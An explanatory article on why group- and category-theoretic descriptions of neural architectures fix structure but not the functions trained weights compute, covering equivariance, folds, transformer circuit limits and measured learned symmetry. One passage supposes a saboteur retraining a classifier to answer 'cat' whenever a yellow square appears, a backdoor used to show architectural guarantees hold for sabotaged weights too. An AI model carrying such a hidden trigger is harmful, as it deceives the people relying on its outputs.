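# Why algebraic descriptions of neural architectures say little about the functions trained networks learn

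## What does an algebraic description of a neural architecture describe?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Engineers choose the pattern, and training, an automatic search guided by examples, sets the weights. Group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) and category theory (the mathematics of structure and composition) can describe the pattern precisely. Such a description does not specify the weights, so it does not necessarily show what the trained network does.

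In symbols, a network is a parametric map f: P × X → Y. Here X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, and P the set of all settings of the weights. People use the word "network" for three different things that this notation keeps apart:

- The architecture is the map f itself, with the weights θ still free to be anything in P.
- The trained weights are one particular point θ* of P.
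- The learned function is f(θ*, ·), an ordinary function from X to Y with nothing left to adjust.

The toy architecture f((a, b), x) = ax + b has two weights, a and b. Fitting it to the data points (0, 1) and (1, 3) gives a = 2 and b = 1, so the learned function is 2x + 1. Someone who knows only the architecture can tell that the graph will be a straight line, but not whether it rises or falls.

Training usually works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. Every weight moves a little in that direction, and the process repeats. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, count this as one of two simple principles underlying deep learning. The other is feature learning. A feature is a property of the input that the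 network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers pass along. A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable step of its computation. A network for photographs might have a feature for curved edges and a circuit that combines several curved edges into a circle. Both depend on the trained weights θ*, so replacing θ* with random numbers would remove the circle detector while leaving the architecture unchanged.

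### Symmetry, and an image with two pixels

Bronstein and colleagues motivate the algebraic description of architectures with a general difficulty in learning. If all we know about a target function is that nearby inputs give nearby outputs, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. At quite modest dimensions, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and learning from them is possible only because the functions of interest have more regularity than that. For example, whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on where in the frame the cat is.

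By the late nineteenth century mathematicians had several rival geometries and no agreement on how they related. In 1872 Felix Klein proposed to define each geometry by the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Rotations and translations preserve lengths and angles, which belong to Euclidean geometry. A larger family of transformations preserves parallelism, which belongs to affine geometry. Bronstein and colleagues saw a similar "zoo" of architectures in deep learning and proposed to derive each one from the symmetries of its data. The resulting field is called geometric deep learning. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes two aims for the field: building known physical symmetries into new architectures, and bringing the successful existing ones under a common framework.

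The mathematical tool is the group: a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, in which any two can follow one another and each can be undone. Write g·x for the result of applying the transformation g to the input x. A function f is equivariant when

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and x, so that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. If a network draws an outline around the cat, shifting the photograph should shift the outline. Invariance is the case f(g·x) = f(x), where the output does not change, which is what one wants from a network that only has to answer "cat".

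What does this equation do to the weights? Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, work it out for the smallest image in which anything can move. It has two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and the only transformation besides doing nothing is to swap them. A linear layer on this image has four weights:

y₁ = p·x₁ + q·x₂
y₂ = r·x₁ + s·x₂

Swapping the pixels and then applying the layer gives (p·x₂ + q·x₁, r·x₂ + s·x₁). Applying the layer and then swapping gives (r·x₁ + s·x₂, p·x₁ + q·x₂). Equivariance requires these to agree for every image. Comparing the coefficients of x₁ in the first entry gives q = r, and comparing those of x₂ gives p = s. The second entry gives the same two conditions. So the layer's matrix must have rows (a, b) and (b, a), which leaves two free numbers instead of four, and each appears twice. This is called weight sharing, or weight tying, and here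 it follows from the symmetry.

But a and b are still free. Here are three choices, applied to an image with brightness 10 and 4:

| a | b | Output in general | Output for (10, 4) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (x₁, x₂) | (10, 4) | copies the image |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | (7, 7) | averages it |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2) | (3, −3) | takes differences |

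All three layers commute exactly with the swap for every input, but they have little else in common. After the averaging layer, no later layer can recover which pixel was brighter, or whether there was any contrast at all. The difference layer preserves the contrast but removes the overall brightness. For general a and b, the layer multiplies the average part of the image by a + b and the difference part by a − b. The symmetry guarantees that the two parts never mix, but training determines the sizes of the two multipliers.

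Imposed structure is a property that the design guarantees for every setting of the weights. For example, the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, a) is equivariant for any values of a and b. Learned structure is a property of the trained weights that other settings of the same architecture lack. For example, if training produces b = −a, the layer's output does not depend on overall brightness.

The same calculation works for more pixels. On a row of k pixels whose ends join up in a ring, a linear layer that commutes with every shift must have a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place. This is a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position and was the main component of the networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The calculation shows that the filter must be the same at every position, but leaves the numbers in it as free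 as a and b were.

### The same equation in the language of categories

Groups can only describe transformations that can be undone, which excludes much of computing. For example, a program that looks for the shortest route keeps the smallest of several totals and discards the others, which can't be recovered from the one it kept. In *Categorical Deep Learning*, a talk given shortly after the paper, Gavranović (2024) listed other things that geometric deep learning cannot handle, including recursion and programs that read from or write to an external memory. Category theory makes it possible to keep the equation for equivariance without requiring transformations to be reversible.

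A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. Two arrows compose when the first ends at the object where the second begins. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow that leaves other arrows unchanged when composed with them. Sets with functions between them form a category, and so do vector spaces with linear maps. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. An algebra for a functor F from a category to itself is an object A together with an arrow a: F(A) → A.

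That last definition becomes concrete once we choose a functor. Fix a group G and let F send each set X to G × X, the set of pairs (g, x). An algebra for F is then a set A with a function from G × A to A, which takes a transformation and a data point and returns a data point. This function is a group action if the neutral transformation does nothing and applying h and then g is the same as applying their product gh. Category theorists encode these two conditions by giving F extra structure that makes it a monad.

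Now take two algebras for the same functor, (A, a) and (B, b). A homomorphism between them is an arrow f: A → B for which two routes from F(A) to B agree:

f ∘ a = b ∘ F(f)

When F(X) = G × X, both sides of the equation take a pair (g, x). The left-hand side transforms x and then applies f, giving f(g·x). The right-hand side applies f to x and then transforms the result, giving g·f(x). Requiring the two to be equal makes f equivariant, so an equivariant map is a map between two group actions that preserves their structure. Mathematically, this is a restatement, and Gavranović's slides describe it as "in many ways, a trivial step". It is useful because F no longer has to involve a group.

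### Lists, folds and recurrent networks

Let A be a set of items, such as words, and take the functor that sends a set X to 1 + A × X. An element of 1 + A × X is either a marker or a pair of an item and an element of X. An algebra for this functor is therefore a set X together with a starting value r0 in X and a rule r1 that combines an item with an element of X to give a new element of X.

Lists are themselves an algebra of this kind. The starting value is the empty list, Nil, and the rule is Cons(h, t), which puts an item h at the front of a list t. Write out what it means for f to be a homomorphism from lists to some other algebra (X, r0, r1), and two equations result:

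f(Nil) = r0
f(Cons(h, t)) = r1(h, f(t))

Functional programmers call this f a fold, a function on lists (or trees) that applies one rule repeatedly, from the smallest parts upward. If r0 = 0 and r1(h, s) = h + s, the equations give 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)) = 10 for the list 3, 5, 2, so the fold computes the sum. With the same r0, r1(h, s) = 1 + s gives 3, the length of the list, and r1(h, s) = max(h, s) gives 5, its largest element.

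A recurrent neural network, the standard design for text and speech before the transformer, is a fold whose rule has weights. The element of X is the network's hidden state, a vector that summarises the items so far, and r1 is its cell, typically something like tanh(u·h + v·s + c) with weights u, v and c. The fold as written starts from the last item of the list, so a network that reads from left to right corresponds to a list stored in reverse. Gavranović and colleagues regard the two fold equations as a generalisation of equivariance because they specify how the output changes when the list grows by one item, even though adding an item is not a symmetry of the list. Replacing the functor with A + X² gives folds over binary trees, which correspond to recursive neural networks. Reversing the arrows gives coalgebras, which describe processes that keep running and producing output. A recurrent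 network that produces an output at every step is a coalgebra of this kind, a trainable version of a Mealy machine from automata theory.

For any given r0 and r1, exactly one function satisfies the fold equations. This uniqueness theorem does not imply that the algebra determines what a recurrent network computes, because r1 contains the weights. Summing, counting and taking the maximum are all folds, and each is the unique solution for its own r0 and r1.

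### Para, where the weights are explicit

So far the weights have been implicit, in matrix entries or in r1. The two-pixel derivation also assumed linearity, but real networks are nonlinear. To address both problems, Gavranović and colleagues use an existing construction called Para. It is a 2-category, meaning it has arrows between arrows as well as objects and arrows.

In the simplest version of Para, the objects are sets, and an arrow from X to Y is a parametric map, which is a pair (P, f) of a weight set P and a function f: P × X → Y. Stacking a second map (Q, g) on top of (P, f) gives the weight set Q × P and the function that sends ((q, p), x) to g(q, f(p, x)). The data pass through the two layers in order, and the combined map keeps both sets of weights. As Crescenzi notes in the survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), each arrow has its own weight set, which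 distinguishes Para from constructions with one global set of parameters.

The arrows between arrows in Para are reparametrisations. A function r: P′ → P turns a map f with weights in P into one with weights in P′, which sends (p′, x) to f(r(p′), x). The important case is the copy map Δ, which sends p to (p, p) and so lets two layers share a weight. For example, two successive layers that each multiply their input by a single weight compute q·p·x. Precomposing with the copy map makes the two weights equal, so the network computes p²·x. Sharing the weight restricts the functions available, because the network can no longer reverse the sign of its input. Para records where this sharing happens.

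A recurrent network unrolled over a list of three items contains its cell three times, and so has three sets of weights. The copy map ties these to a single set, as practitioners already do. Gavranović and colleagues check that this tying makes the parametric version of the fold equations hold. In the 2-categorical setting they also allow "lax" algebras, whose equations hold only up to a reparametrisation. They prove more generally that, for a broad class of monads, any such algebra equips its weight set with a copy map and a delete map that obey the expected laws. Weight sharing therefore follows from the algebra and does not have to be added separately. In their appendix, they conjecture that cells and fully unrolled networks correspond one to one in this setting.

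Para can represent a trained network. A function from a one-element set into P picks out a single point of P. If that point is θ*, reparametrising the parametric map f by this function gives the plain function f(θ*, ·). But every other point of P gives an arrow of the same type, so the description of the two-pixel layer doesn't favour the difference-taker over the averager. Which one the layer learns depends on the examples, the loss and the optimiser, and these are not part of f.

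### What the position paper claims, and what its authors hope

*Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (2024) gave the categorical deep learning programme its name. The programme describes architectures as algebras and structure-preserving maps. The paper argues that deep learning lacks a connection between two ways of specifying a model. The top-down approach, used in geometric deep learning, is to state constraints that the model must satisfy. The bottom-up approach is to write a sequence of operations in a library such as PyTorch, which makes it hard to establish which constraints the result obeys. Para and the algebras in it are meant to connect the two approaches.

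The paper's central claim is that its algebraic constructions "provide a formal theory of neural network architectures", supply formal criteria for when weight tying is correct, and inform the design of new architectures. It calls this a position and introduces it as a hypothesis. The derivations bear out the first two parts for the families the paper treats. Graph networks, spherical and group convolutions, recurrent networks and recursive networks all follow from the same few definitions, and a reader can check the algebra by hand. The paper contains no experiments, but a claim about the form of architectures doesn't need any. The "All" in the title is more of an ambition. "Correct" here means only that the shared weights are consistent with the recursion they are supposed to implement, so a recurrent network with correctly tied weights can still answer every question wrongly.

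The last section, "New Horizons", is more speculative. It hypothesises networks that learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code", and suggests specifying networks that can learn only well-typed functions. The hope is to eventually specify "the kinds of arguments the neural networks can use" to reach their conclusions, which the section presents as a path to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI".

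Of these hopes, well-typedness is close to what the paper proves. Like equivariance, it can be built into a design and could hold for every setting of the weights. It is also a weak constraint, as equivariance is, because a function that sorts a list of numbers, one that reverses it and one that always returns the empty list all have the same type. Control over the arguments a network uses is much further from what the paper proves, since the algebra would have to constrain the rule inside the cell, and the fold equations leave that rule to training. The paper states this part as a hope and gives no construction for it.

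### The programme since 2024

The paper soon had commercial consequences. Two of its six authors, Gavranović and Lessard, worked at Symbolica, a symbolic reasoning start-up, and the other four, including Andrew Dudzik, worked at Google DeepMind. In *Category Theorists in AI*, the mathematician Baez (2025) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla put a further $30 million into Symbolica because of the new direction. The company hired several category theorists. According to Baez, its founder had never been fully convinced, and after continued disagreements he fired some of them and another resigned. Part of the wider community has since moved to work funded by ARIA, a British research agency with a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. One recipient, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), applies category theory to verification.

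Four of the six made their case to a wider public in late 2025, on a podcast with Taco Cohen, who co-wrote *Geometric Deep Learning*. According to the host's notes to *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), Dudzik argued that language models recognise patterns in long sums but lack the internal machinery to carry a digit. That is an empirical claim about trained models, so it needs evidence from them. The proposed remedy is to use category theory to design architectures in which such machinery would be easier to learn.

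Other researchers have extended the algebra. Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, generalizes equivariance from groups to categories and proves universal approximation theorems for the resulting networks. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) also treats universal approximation, for coalgebras. Such a theorem shows that, for any target function of the permitted kind, some network of the given design approximates it as closely as one likes, but it doesn't show which of these functions training will find. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) aims more directly at verifiability. It connects logical theories to architectures by combining Para with Lawvere theories, which describe operations and the laws they obey in categorical terms.

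Gavranović's recent work has turned to programming languages. *TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026), a conference abstract, credits the programme with a systematic way to reason about and implement architectures, loss functions, optimisers and whole supervised learning systems. Like the central claim of 2024, this is a claim about design and implementation. The abstract presents a software library in which arrays can be shaped like trees as well as rectangles, and requesting a position that a given tree does not have causes an error before the program runs. The project's page describes *TensorType* as being at a very early stage, with rapid prototyping of structured architectures as its main purpose for now. On the practical payoff, the CyberCat Institute (2026) writes that the idea "sounds like it should revolutionise machine learning, but then doesn't", in a post about joint work with Gavranović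 on a categorical derivation of backpropagation for a richer programming language.

Gavranović's essay "Types and Neural Networks", from April 2026, returns to the hope of well-typed output. According to extracts on the news aggregator Feedbagel (2026), most frontier models learn to produce a list of tokens, the fragments of text they work in, and typechecking of the code they write is separate from their training. Announcing the essay under the handle bgavran (2026), Gavranović said he had started by asking how to train a network to generate a dependent pair that is correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the type of the second component depends on the value of the first, as with a number n and a list of exactly n items. A network built to this specification would get the length right even with random weights. Which number it produced, and which items it put in the list, would still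 depend on θ*.

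## What does such a description rule out, and what does it leave open?

Suppose three copies of an image classifier share a design that makes their output exactly invariant to shifts of the photograph. The first has random weights. The second has had ordinary training and recognises cats. A saboteur has retrained the third to answer "cat" whenever a small yellow square appears in the picture. The invariance theorem holds for all three copies. In the third, the invariance helps the saboteur, because the yellow square works wherever it appears in the frame.

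The general argument is short:

1. A guarantee that follows from an architecture alone has the form "for every θ in P, the function f(θ, ·) has property Q".
2. Random, trained and sabotaged weights are all points of P.
3. Therefore Q holds for all of them and cannot tell them apart.

Whatever does tell them apart, such as the ability to recognise cats, must come from something other than the architecture.

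The guarantee still rules out some functions. No amount of data will train this classifier to answer "cat" only for cats on the left of the frame, because no setting of its weights computes that function. When some setting does compute a function, training may or may not find it.

### Adding a condition about the data

The argument does not apply to theorems of the form "for every θ, if f(θ, ·) fits this data, then R". Such a theorem also holds for random weights, but almost always vacuously, because random weights almost never fit the data. Once we have checked that a trained network fits the data, we can conclude R for it, but the theorem gives us no grounds to conclude R for a random network that doesn't fit.

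A single example can fix the behaviour of the two-pixel layer with matrix rows (a, b) and (b, a) on every image. If the layer must send the image (10, 4) to (3, −3), then 10a + 4b = 3 and 4a + 10b = −3. The only solution is a = 1/2, b = −1/2, the layer that takes differences. One example is enough here because the symmetry leaves only two weights to determine. An unrestricted layer has four, and the same example gives only two equations for them. The example must also be informative, since requiring (5, 5) to go to (0, 0) gives only a + b = 0, which leaves the multiplier on the contrast free.

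Any result about a trained network that starts from its architecture also needs a premise about the data, the training method or the network's measured behaviour. Such results are much harder to prove for deep networks, partly because many different settings of the weights can produce the same function.

### How much freedom does equivariance leave?

Let W(i, j) be the weight that connects input pixel j to output pixel i. Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, writes the equivariance condition entry by entry:

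W(i, j) = W(g·i, g·j) for every transformation g

The transformations therefore sort the pairs (i, j) into classes, and all pairs in a class share one free weight. A ring of n pixels has one class for each of the n possible distances from i to j in a fixed direction, so n of the n² weights remain free, or a thousand out of a million for a ring of 1,000 pixels.

A larger symmetry group leaves fewer free weights. If the inputs are an unordered set, every reordering counts as a symmetry, and only two classes of pairs remain, those with i = j and those with i ≠ j. The layer then has two free linear weights out of a million. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) describes this layer, which is the basis of PointNet, an architecture for point clouds. Each output is one weight times the corresponding input, plus another weight times the sum of all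 the inputs, plus a constant.

This still leaves much of the network's behavior open. Real networks stack several layers with nonlinear functions between them and run many channels in parallel, with separate weights for each pair of channels. Pacini and colleagues recount a 2020 result by Segol and Lipman that three PointNet layers with enough channels can approximate every continuous function that is equivariant to reorderings. The design therefore excludes no functions beyond those the symmetry excludes, even though the weight count fell from a million to two per pair of channels.

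Ravanbakhsh proved a general theorem of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. It has four conditions:

- The group is finite and acts by permuting the inputs and the outputs.
- The group acts "regularly" on each channel of the hidden layer, which means that exactly one transformation takes any given hidden unit to any other.
- The number of channels can be as large as necessary.
- The approximation is over a closed and bounded set of inputs.

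Some choice of weights then brings the network within any given tolerance of any continuous equivariant function. The proof starts with an ordinary network that approximates the target and ignores the symmetry. Each transformation is applied to the input and undone on the network's output. The average of the results is exactly equivariant, and it stays within the tolerance because the target is equivariant too. The last step rewrites this average as an equivariant network with one hidden unit per transformation in each channel. For commutative groups, such as the shifts of a ring, the theorem needs no special condition on the hidden layer. A convolutional network with one hidden layer is therefore universal, provided its filters can span the whole image. Maruyama's approximation theorems show that moving from groups to categories does not reduce this freedom.

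Weights exist both for a classifier that labels every photograph correctly and for one that labels every photograph incorrectly, provided both classifiers are continuous and unaffected by shifts. A network of fixed size can represent fewer functions than the theorems allow, and the sizes the theorems require can be impractically large. For example, a regular hidden layer for reorderings of ten items needs 10! = 3,628,800 units per channel.

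Some designs exclude more than their symmetry requires. Pacini and colleagues consider convolutional networks whose filters cover a single pixel. At any depth, such a network applies the same function to each pixel separately, so it can't subtract the average brightness from every pixel, although that operation is equivariant. Standard graph networks have a different limit, described by the Weisfeiler–Leman test. The test starts with all nodes the same colour and repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours. It can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours of the same colour. If the nodes carry no other information, a standard graph network can't distinguish the two graphs either, whatever its weights.

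Pacini and colleagues also show that adding layers of the same kind enlarges the class of reachable functions only up to some finite depth. They leave open when such networks can be trained efficiently.

### How much freedom does recursion leave?

A recurrent network is a fold whose rule has weights. Which functions does the fold structure exclude? Gibbons, Hutton and Altenkirch (2001), in *When is a function a fold or an unfold?*, give an exact criterion. A function h on lists is a fold if and only if, for every item x and all lists s and t,

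h(s) = h(t) implies h(Cons(x, s)) = h(Cons(x, t))

In other words, if two lists give the same result, they must still do so after the same item is added to the front of both. Every fold satisfies this criterion, because its rule uses only the new item and the result so far. Conversely, any h that satisfies it is a fold. We can define its rule r1(x, v) by choosing any list whose result is v, putting x in front of it and applying h. The criterion ensures that the choice of list makes no difference. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it does not necessarily yield a program for r1. Weber and Caldwell's *Constructively Characterizing Fold and Unfold* gives versions that do, with machine-checked proofs.

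The function that adds up a list and rounds the total down to a whole number is not a fold. The one-item lists 0.3 and 0.6 both give 0, but putting 0.5 in front of each makes the totals 0.8 and 1.1, which round down to 0 and 1. Keeping the exact total as the state and rounding only at the end easily fixes this. Gibbons and colleagues give a similar example with trees. Checking whether a tree is balanced, with all its leaves at the same depth, is not a fold, because joining two balanced trees gives a balanced tree only if their depths match. Computing depth and balance together is a fold.

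The same repair works for every function on lists. A fold that starts with the empty list and uses Cons as its rule copies its input, so any function h can be written as this fold followed by h as the output map. Recursion alone therefore excludes nothing if the state can be as large as the input and the output map can be anything. Limiting the state does exclude some functions, because a state with k possible values can sort input lists into at most k kinds. A one-bit state, for example, cannot distinguish all three of the lengths zero, one and two. But a hidden state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so its limit is hardly restrictive.

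Even a one-bit state leaves important choices to training. Here are three folds on lists of zeros and ones, all with starting value 0. The columns give the new state for each combination of item h and old state s:

| Function | Rule r1(h, s) | h=0, s=0 | h=0, s=1 | h=1, s=0 | h=1, s=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones odd?) | h + s mod 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum (is there a one?) | max(h, s) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
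| First element | h | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three use the same recursion. Parity and maximum differ in only one table entry, but they disagree on 524,287 of the 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 items.

### Guarantees that survive any training

These guarantees hold for any weights, which is also why they are valuable. Testing a classifier on ten thousand shifted photographs may reveal a failure of invariance, but passing the test doesn't prove that the classifier is invariant. A theorem does prove it, even for photographs nobody has taken yet, and it still holds after someone retrains the model on new data.

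Gavranović and colleagues mention fairness as an application. If a lender's model is invariant to changes in the applicant's recorded sex, two applications that differ only in that entry get the same answer for any weights. This is a stronger assurance than an audit could give, but it covers only that entry. Occupation and first name often correlate with sex, and the model can still use them.

Dependent types let the designer specify more of a function's behaviour, which leaves less for the network to learn. For example, a dependent type can require the output to be a sorted rearrangement of the input. Only one function does that, so an architecture that enforced this type would sort correctly even with random weights. Training could not change the output, and an ordinary sorting program would work just as well.

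### What can no transformer of fixed depth compute?

A more surprising limit is that one pass through a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a shallow computation however long the input. The transformer's main component is attention, in which each position in the text takes an average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. All positions do this in parallel, and the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text.

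*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that make this precise using two classes of logical circuit. In both classes, the circuit's depth stays constant and its size grows at most polynomially with the input length. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. If every number inside a transformer has a fixed number of bits, one pass can compute only functions in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, one pass can compute only functions in TC⁰. AC⁰ contains neither majority nor parity, so a fixed-precision transformer cannot compute parity at every length in one pass, whatever its weights, although a one-bit fold can.

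These are upper bounds, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves exact equivalences for transformers with polynomially many filler symbols after the input. Such transformers compute exactly AC⁰ with constant precision and exactly TC⁰ with growing precision, provided a simple program can construct the transformer for each input length. Neither the width nor the choice between two common idealisations of attention changes the class, as long as each position has enough bits to encode where it is, but repeating a block of layers more often as the input grows raises it.

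A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, also raises the limit on what a transformer can compute, because the model takes each new token as input for another pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with polynomially many such tokens, an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn these limits into predictions about trained models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. They prove that if a transformer's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, "no matter how it was trained".

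They tested this on the problem of multiplying a list of group elements, which is a fold whose state is the running product. For the group A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, they take the ceiling to be chance, or 1 in 60. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running product solved lists of every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased this chain. Transformers trained without a chain did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, though deeper networks could handle longer lists before failing. The theorems concern growing inputs, so at any one length, a deep enough network may still succeed.

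The prediction for A₅ also depends on the precision. Multiplying a sequence of permutations takes only polynomial time, so proving that TC⁰ circuits can't do it would separate TC⁰ from polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed that separation as an open problem in August 2026. At logarithmic precision, the chance-level ceiling therefore depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes, even if experiments match the prediction.

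For ordinary mathematics problems, nobody knows the ceiling. He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling its sentences did little harm, but shuffling its tokens did as much harm as erasing it.

Another of their theorems is conditional, as a conclusion about a trained model must be. If a model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling by some margin, then no shallow computation can reproduce its distribution of chains to within that margin. The architecture and the measured accuracy together imply that the chain must contain serial work. They do not determine which procedure the model follows, and the theorem does not require the chain to be readable or to state the model's real reasons.

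### Are transformers "higher-order reasoners"?

*The Topos of Transformer Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2024) uses category theory to describe what transformers can express. It starts with ReLU networks, whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks compute piecewise-linear functions, which form a kind of category called a pretopos. A topos has more structure, including an object that represents the arrows from A to B for any objects A and B, so functions can themselves be inputs and outputs. Logicians can interpret first-order logic in a pretopos, and higher-order logic, which also quantifies over properties and functions, in a topos.

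Villani and McBurney split attention into two steps. The first, **choose**, maps the input to a linear function, and the second, **eval**, applies that function to the same input. Because **choose** outputs functions, they place the transformer in a topos they build from the piecewise-linear category. They conclude that older kinds of network are first-order, "whereas transformers are higher-order reasoners".

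The split is a good description of attention, in which the input determines the matrix that acts on it. But the split does not support the conclusion about reasoning. The construction embeds the whole piecewise-linear category in the topos, so the topos also contains ReLU networks. Any function g can be split in the same way, with **choose** sending x to the constant function with value g(x) and **eval** applying that function. A transformer also has the same place in the topos whether its weights are trained, random, or all zero.

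Mathematicians can use the logic of a topos to reason about its objects and arrows, but a network's being in the topos doesn't mean that it carries out inferences in that logic. Results from circuit complexity bear more directly on what a transformer can decide about its input, and they set limits on it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the circuit class TC⁰ corresponds to first-order logic with some arithmetic on positions and an extra quantifier meaning "for most positions". A single pass of a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can decide only properties that this logic can express, whatever its weights.

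## Do trained networks have the symmetries they were designed to have?

The classifier with the yellow square was exactly invariant to shifts by assumption, but few real image classifiers are. Convolutional networks are the textbook example of built-in shift symmetry, yet they contain ordinary components that break it, and training can increase the asymmetry. Networks with no built-in symmetry often learn a good approximation of one from their data.

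### Position information from the image border

A convolution commutes exactly with shifts when opposite edges of the image are joined, so that pixels shifted off one side reappear on the other. In an ordinary photograph the edges aren't joined, and a filter centred on an edge pixel reaches beyond the image. The usual fix is zero padding, which fills in the missing neighbours with zeros.

A filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour shifts a row of five pixels one place to the left. If only the far-right pixel is bright, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the output is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). If only the far-left pixel is bright, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the copy would land outside the row, so the output is all zeros. Taking the maximum over all positions should discard location, but it gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. On a ring, the copy would reappear at the opposite end, and the maximum would be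 1 in both cases.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) tested the two-dimensional version. They put the same patch in the top-left or bottom-right of an image and trained a network to tell which. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by a maximum over all positions. It classified perfectly, whereas a shift-invariant network could do no better than chance. Islam and colleagues independently found the same effect.

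The effect also reaches far from the border, because each layer passes border information further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert added black margins of up to 512 pixels around their test images. ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, could still tell the positions apart with a margin of 128 pixels. In a standard 224-pixel picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

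The networks' weights affected how far from the border they could locate the patch. With random convolutional weights, they could locate it only fairly close to the border. With weights from ordinary ImageNet training, they could locate it further in, although that training hadn't taught them to report position. Networks trained on the location task itself could locate it furthest in. ImageNet training may strengthen the effect because position is informative in photographs, where the sky tends to be at the top.

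The theorem about convolutions still holds, but it doesn't apply to zero-padded networks. Circular padding restores the symmetry, although it also joins the left edge of the image to the right edge.

### Aliasing in downsampling and nonlinear layers

Convolutional networks usually shrink the image as they go, for example by keeping every second pixel. If a ring of eight pixels has fine stripes, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh pixels gives (1, 1, 1, 1). If the stripes are first shifted by one pixel, the same step gives (0, 0, 0, 0). This effect, called aliasing, occurs because the stripes are too fine for the coarser grid, so they turn into a uniform patch whose brightness depends on their original position.

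Layers that act on each pixel separately preserve symmetry under shifts by whole pixels, but they can break it when a camera movement shifts the image by half a pixel. ReLU cuts off the negative part of a smooth wave and leaves sharp corners. These corners contain ripples finer than the pixel grid can represent, which also alias.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, calculated the resulting error. Write the image as a sum of waves, where H(n, m) is the strength of the wave with n cycles across and m cycles down, and let Alias(n) be the number of cycles that the grid makes n look like. For a small sideways shift at rate v, the squared error is

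(2π)² v² Σ H(n, m)² (Alias(n) − n)²

A wave that the grid represents faithfully contributes nothing. An aliased wave moves by the wrong amount, and possibly in the wrong direction.

### The Lie derivative, and a survey of 410 image models

To measure such errors in any network, Gruver and colleagues transform the input by a small amount t, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and calculate how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

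L f(x) = d/dt [g₋ₜ·f(gₜ·x)] at t = 0

This is the Lie derivative of f. If f is equivariant, the expression in brackets does not depend on t, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖L f(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs. A classifier's output should be invariant, so there is no output transformation to undo.

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so the total error splits into one contribution per layer, which later layers magnify or dampen. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to downsampling and nonlinear layers. In vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence, the conversion into patches contributed the most.

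They then surveyed 410 pretrained image classifiers. At equal test accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers or other designs, and transformers often had smaller equivariance error. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture. BlurPool, a smoothing step designed to prevent aliasing, reduced the equivariance error of one convolutional network. A better training recipe reduced the error of a nearly identical network by about as much, even though the recipe relied heavily on blending training images together, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

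These models date from 2022 or earlier. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found that convolutional networks are more equivariant than transformers. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but they measured equivariance in the intermediate layers. For each channel, they compared its activations on a transformed image with the transformed activations of every channel on the original image, and recorded the highest correlation.

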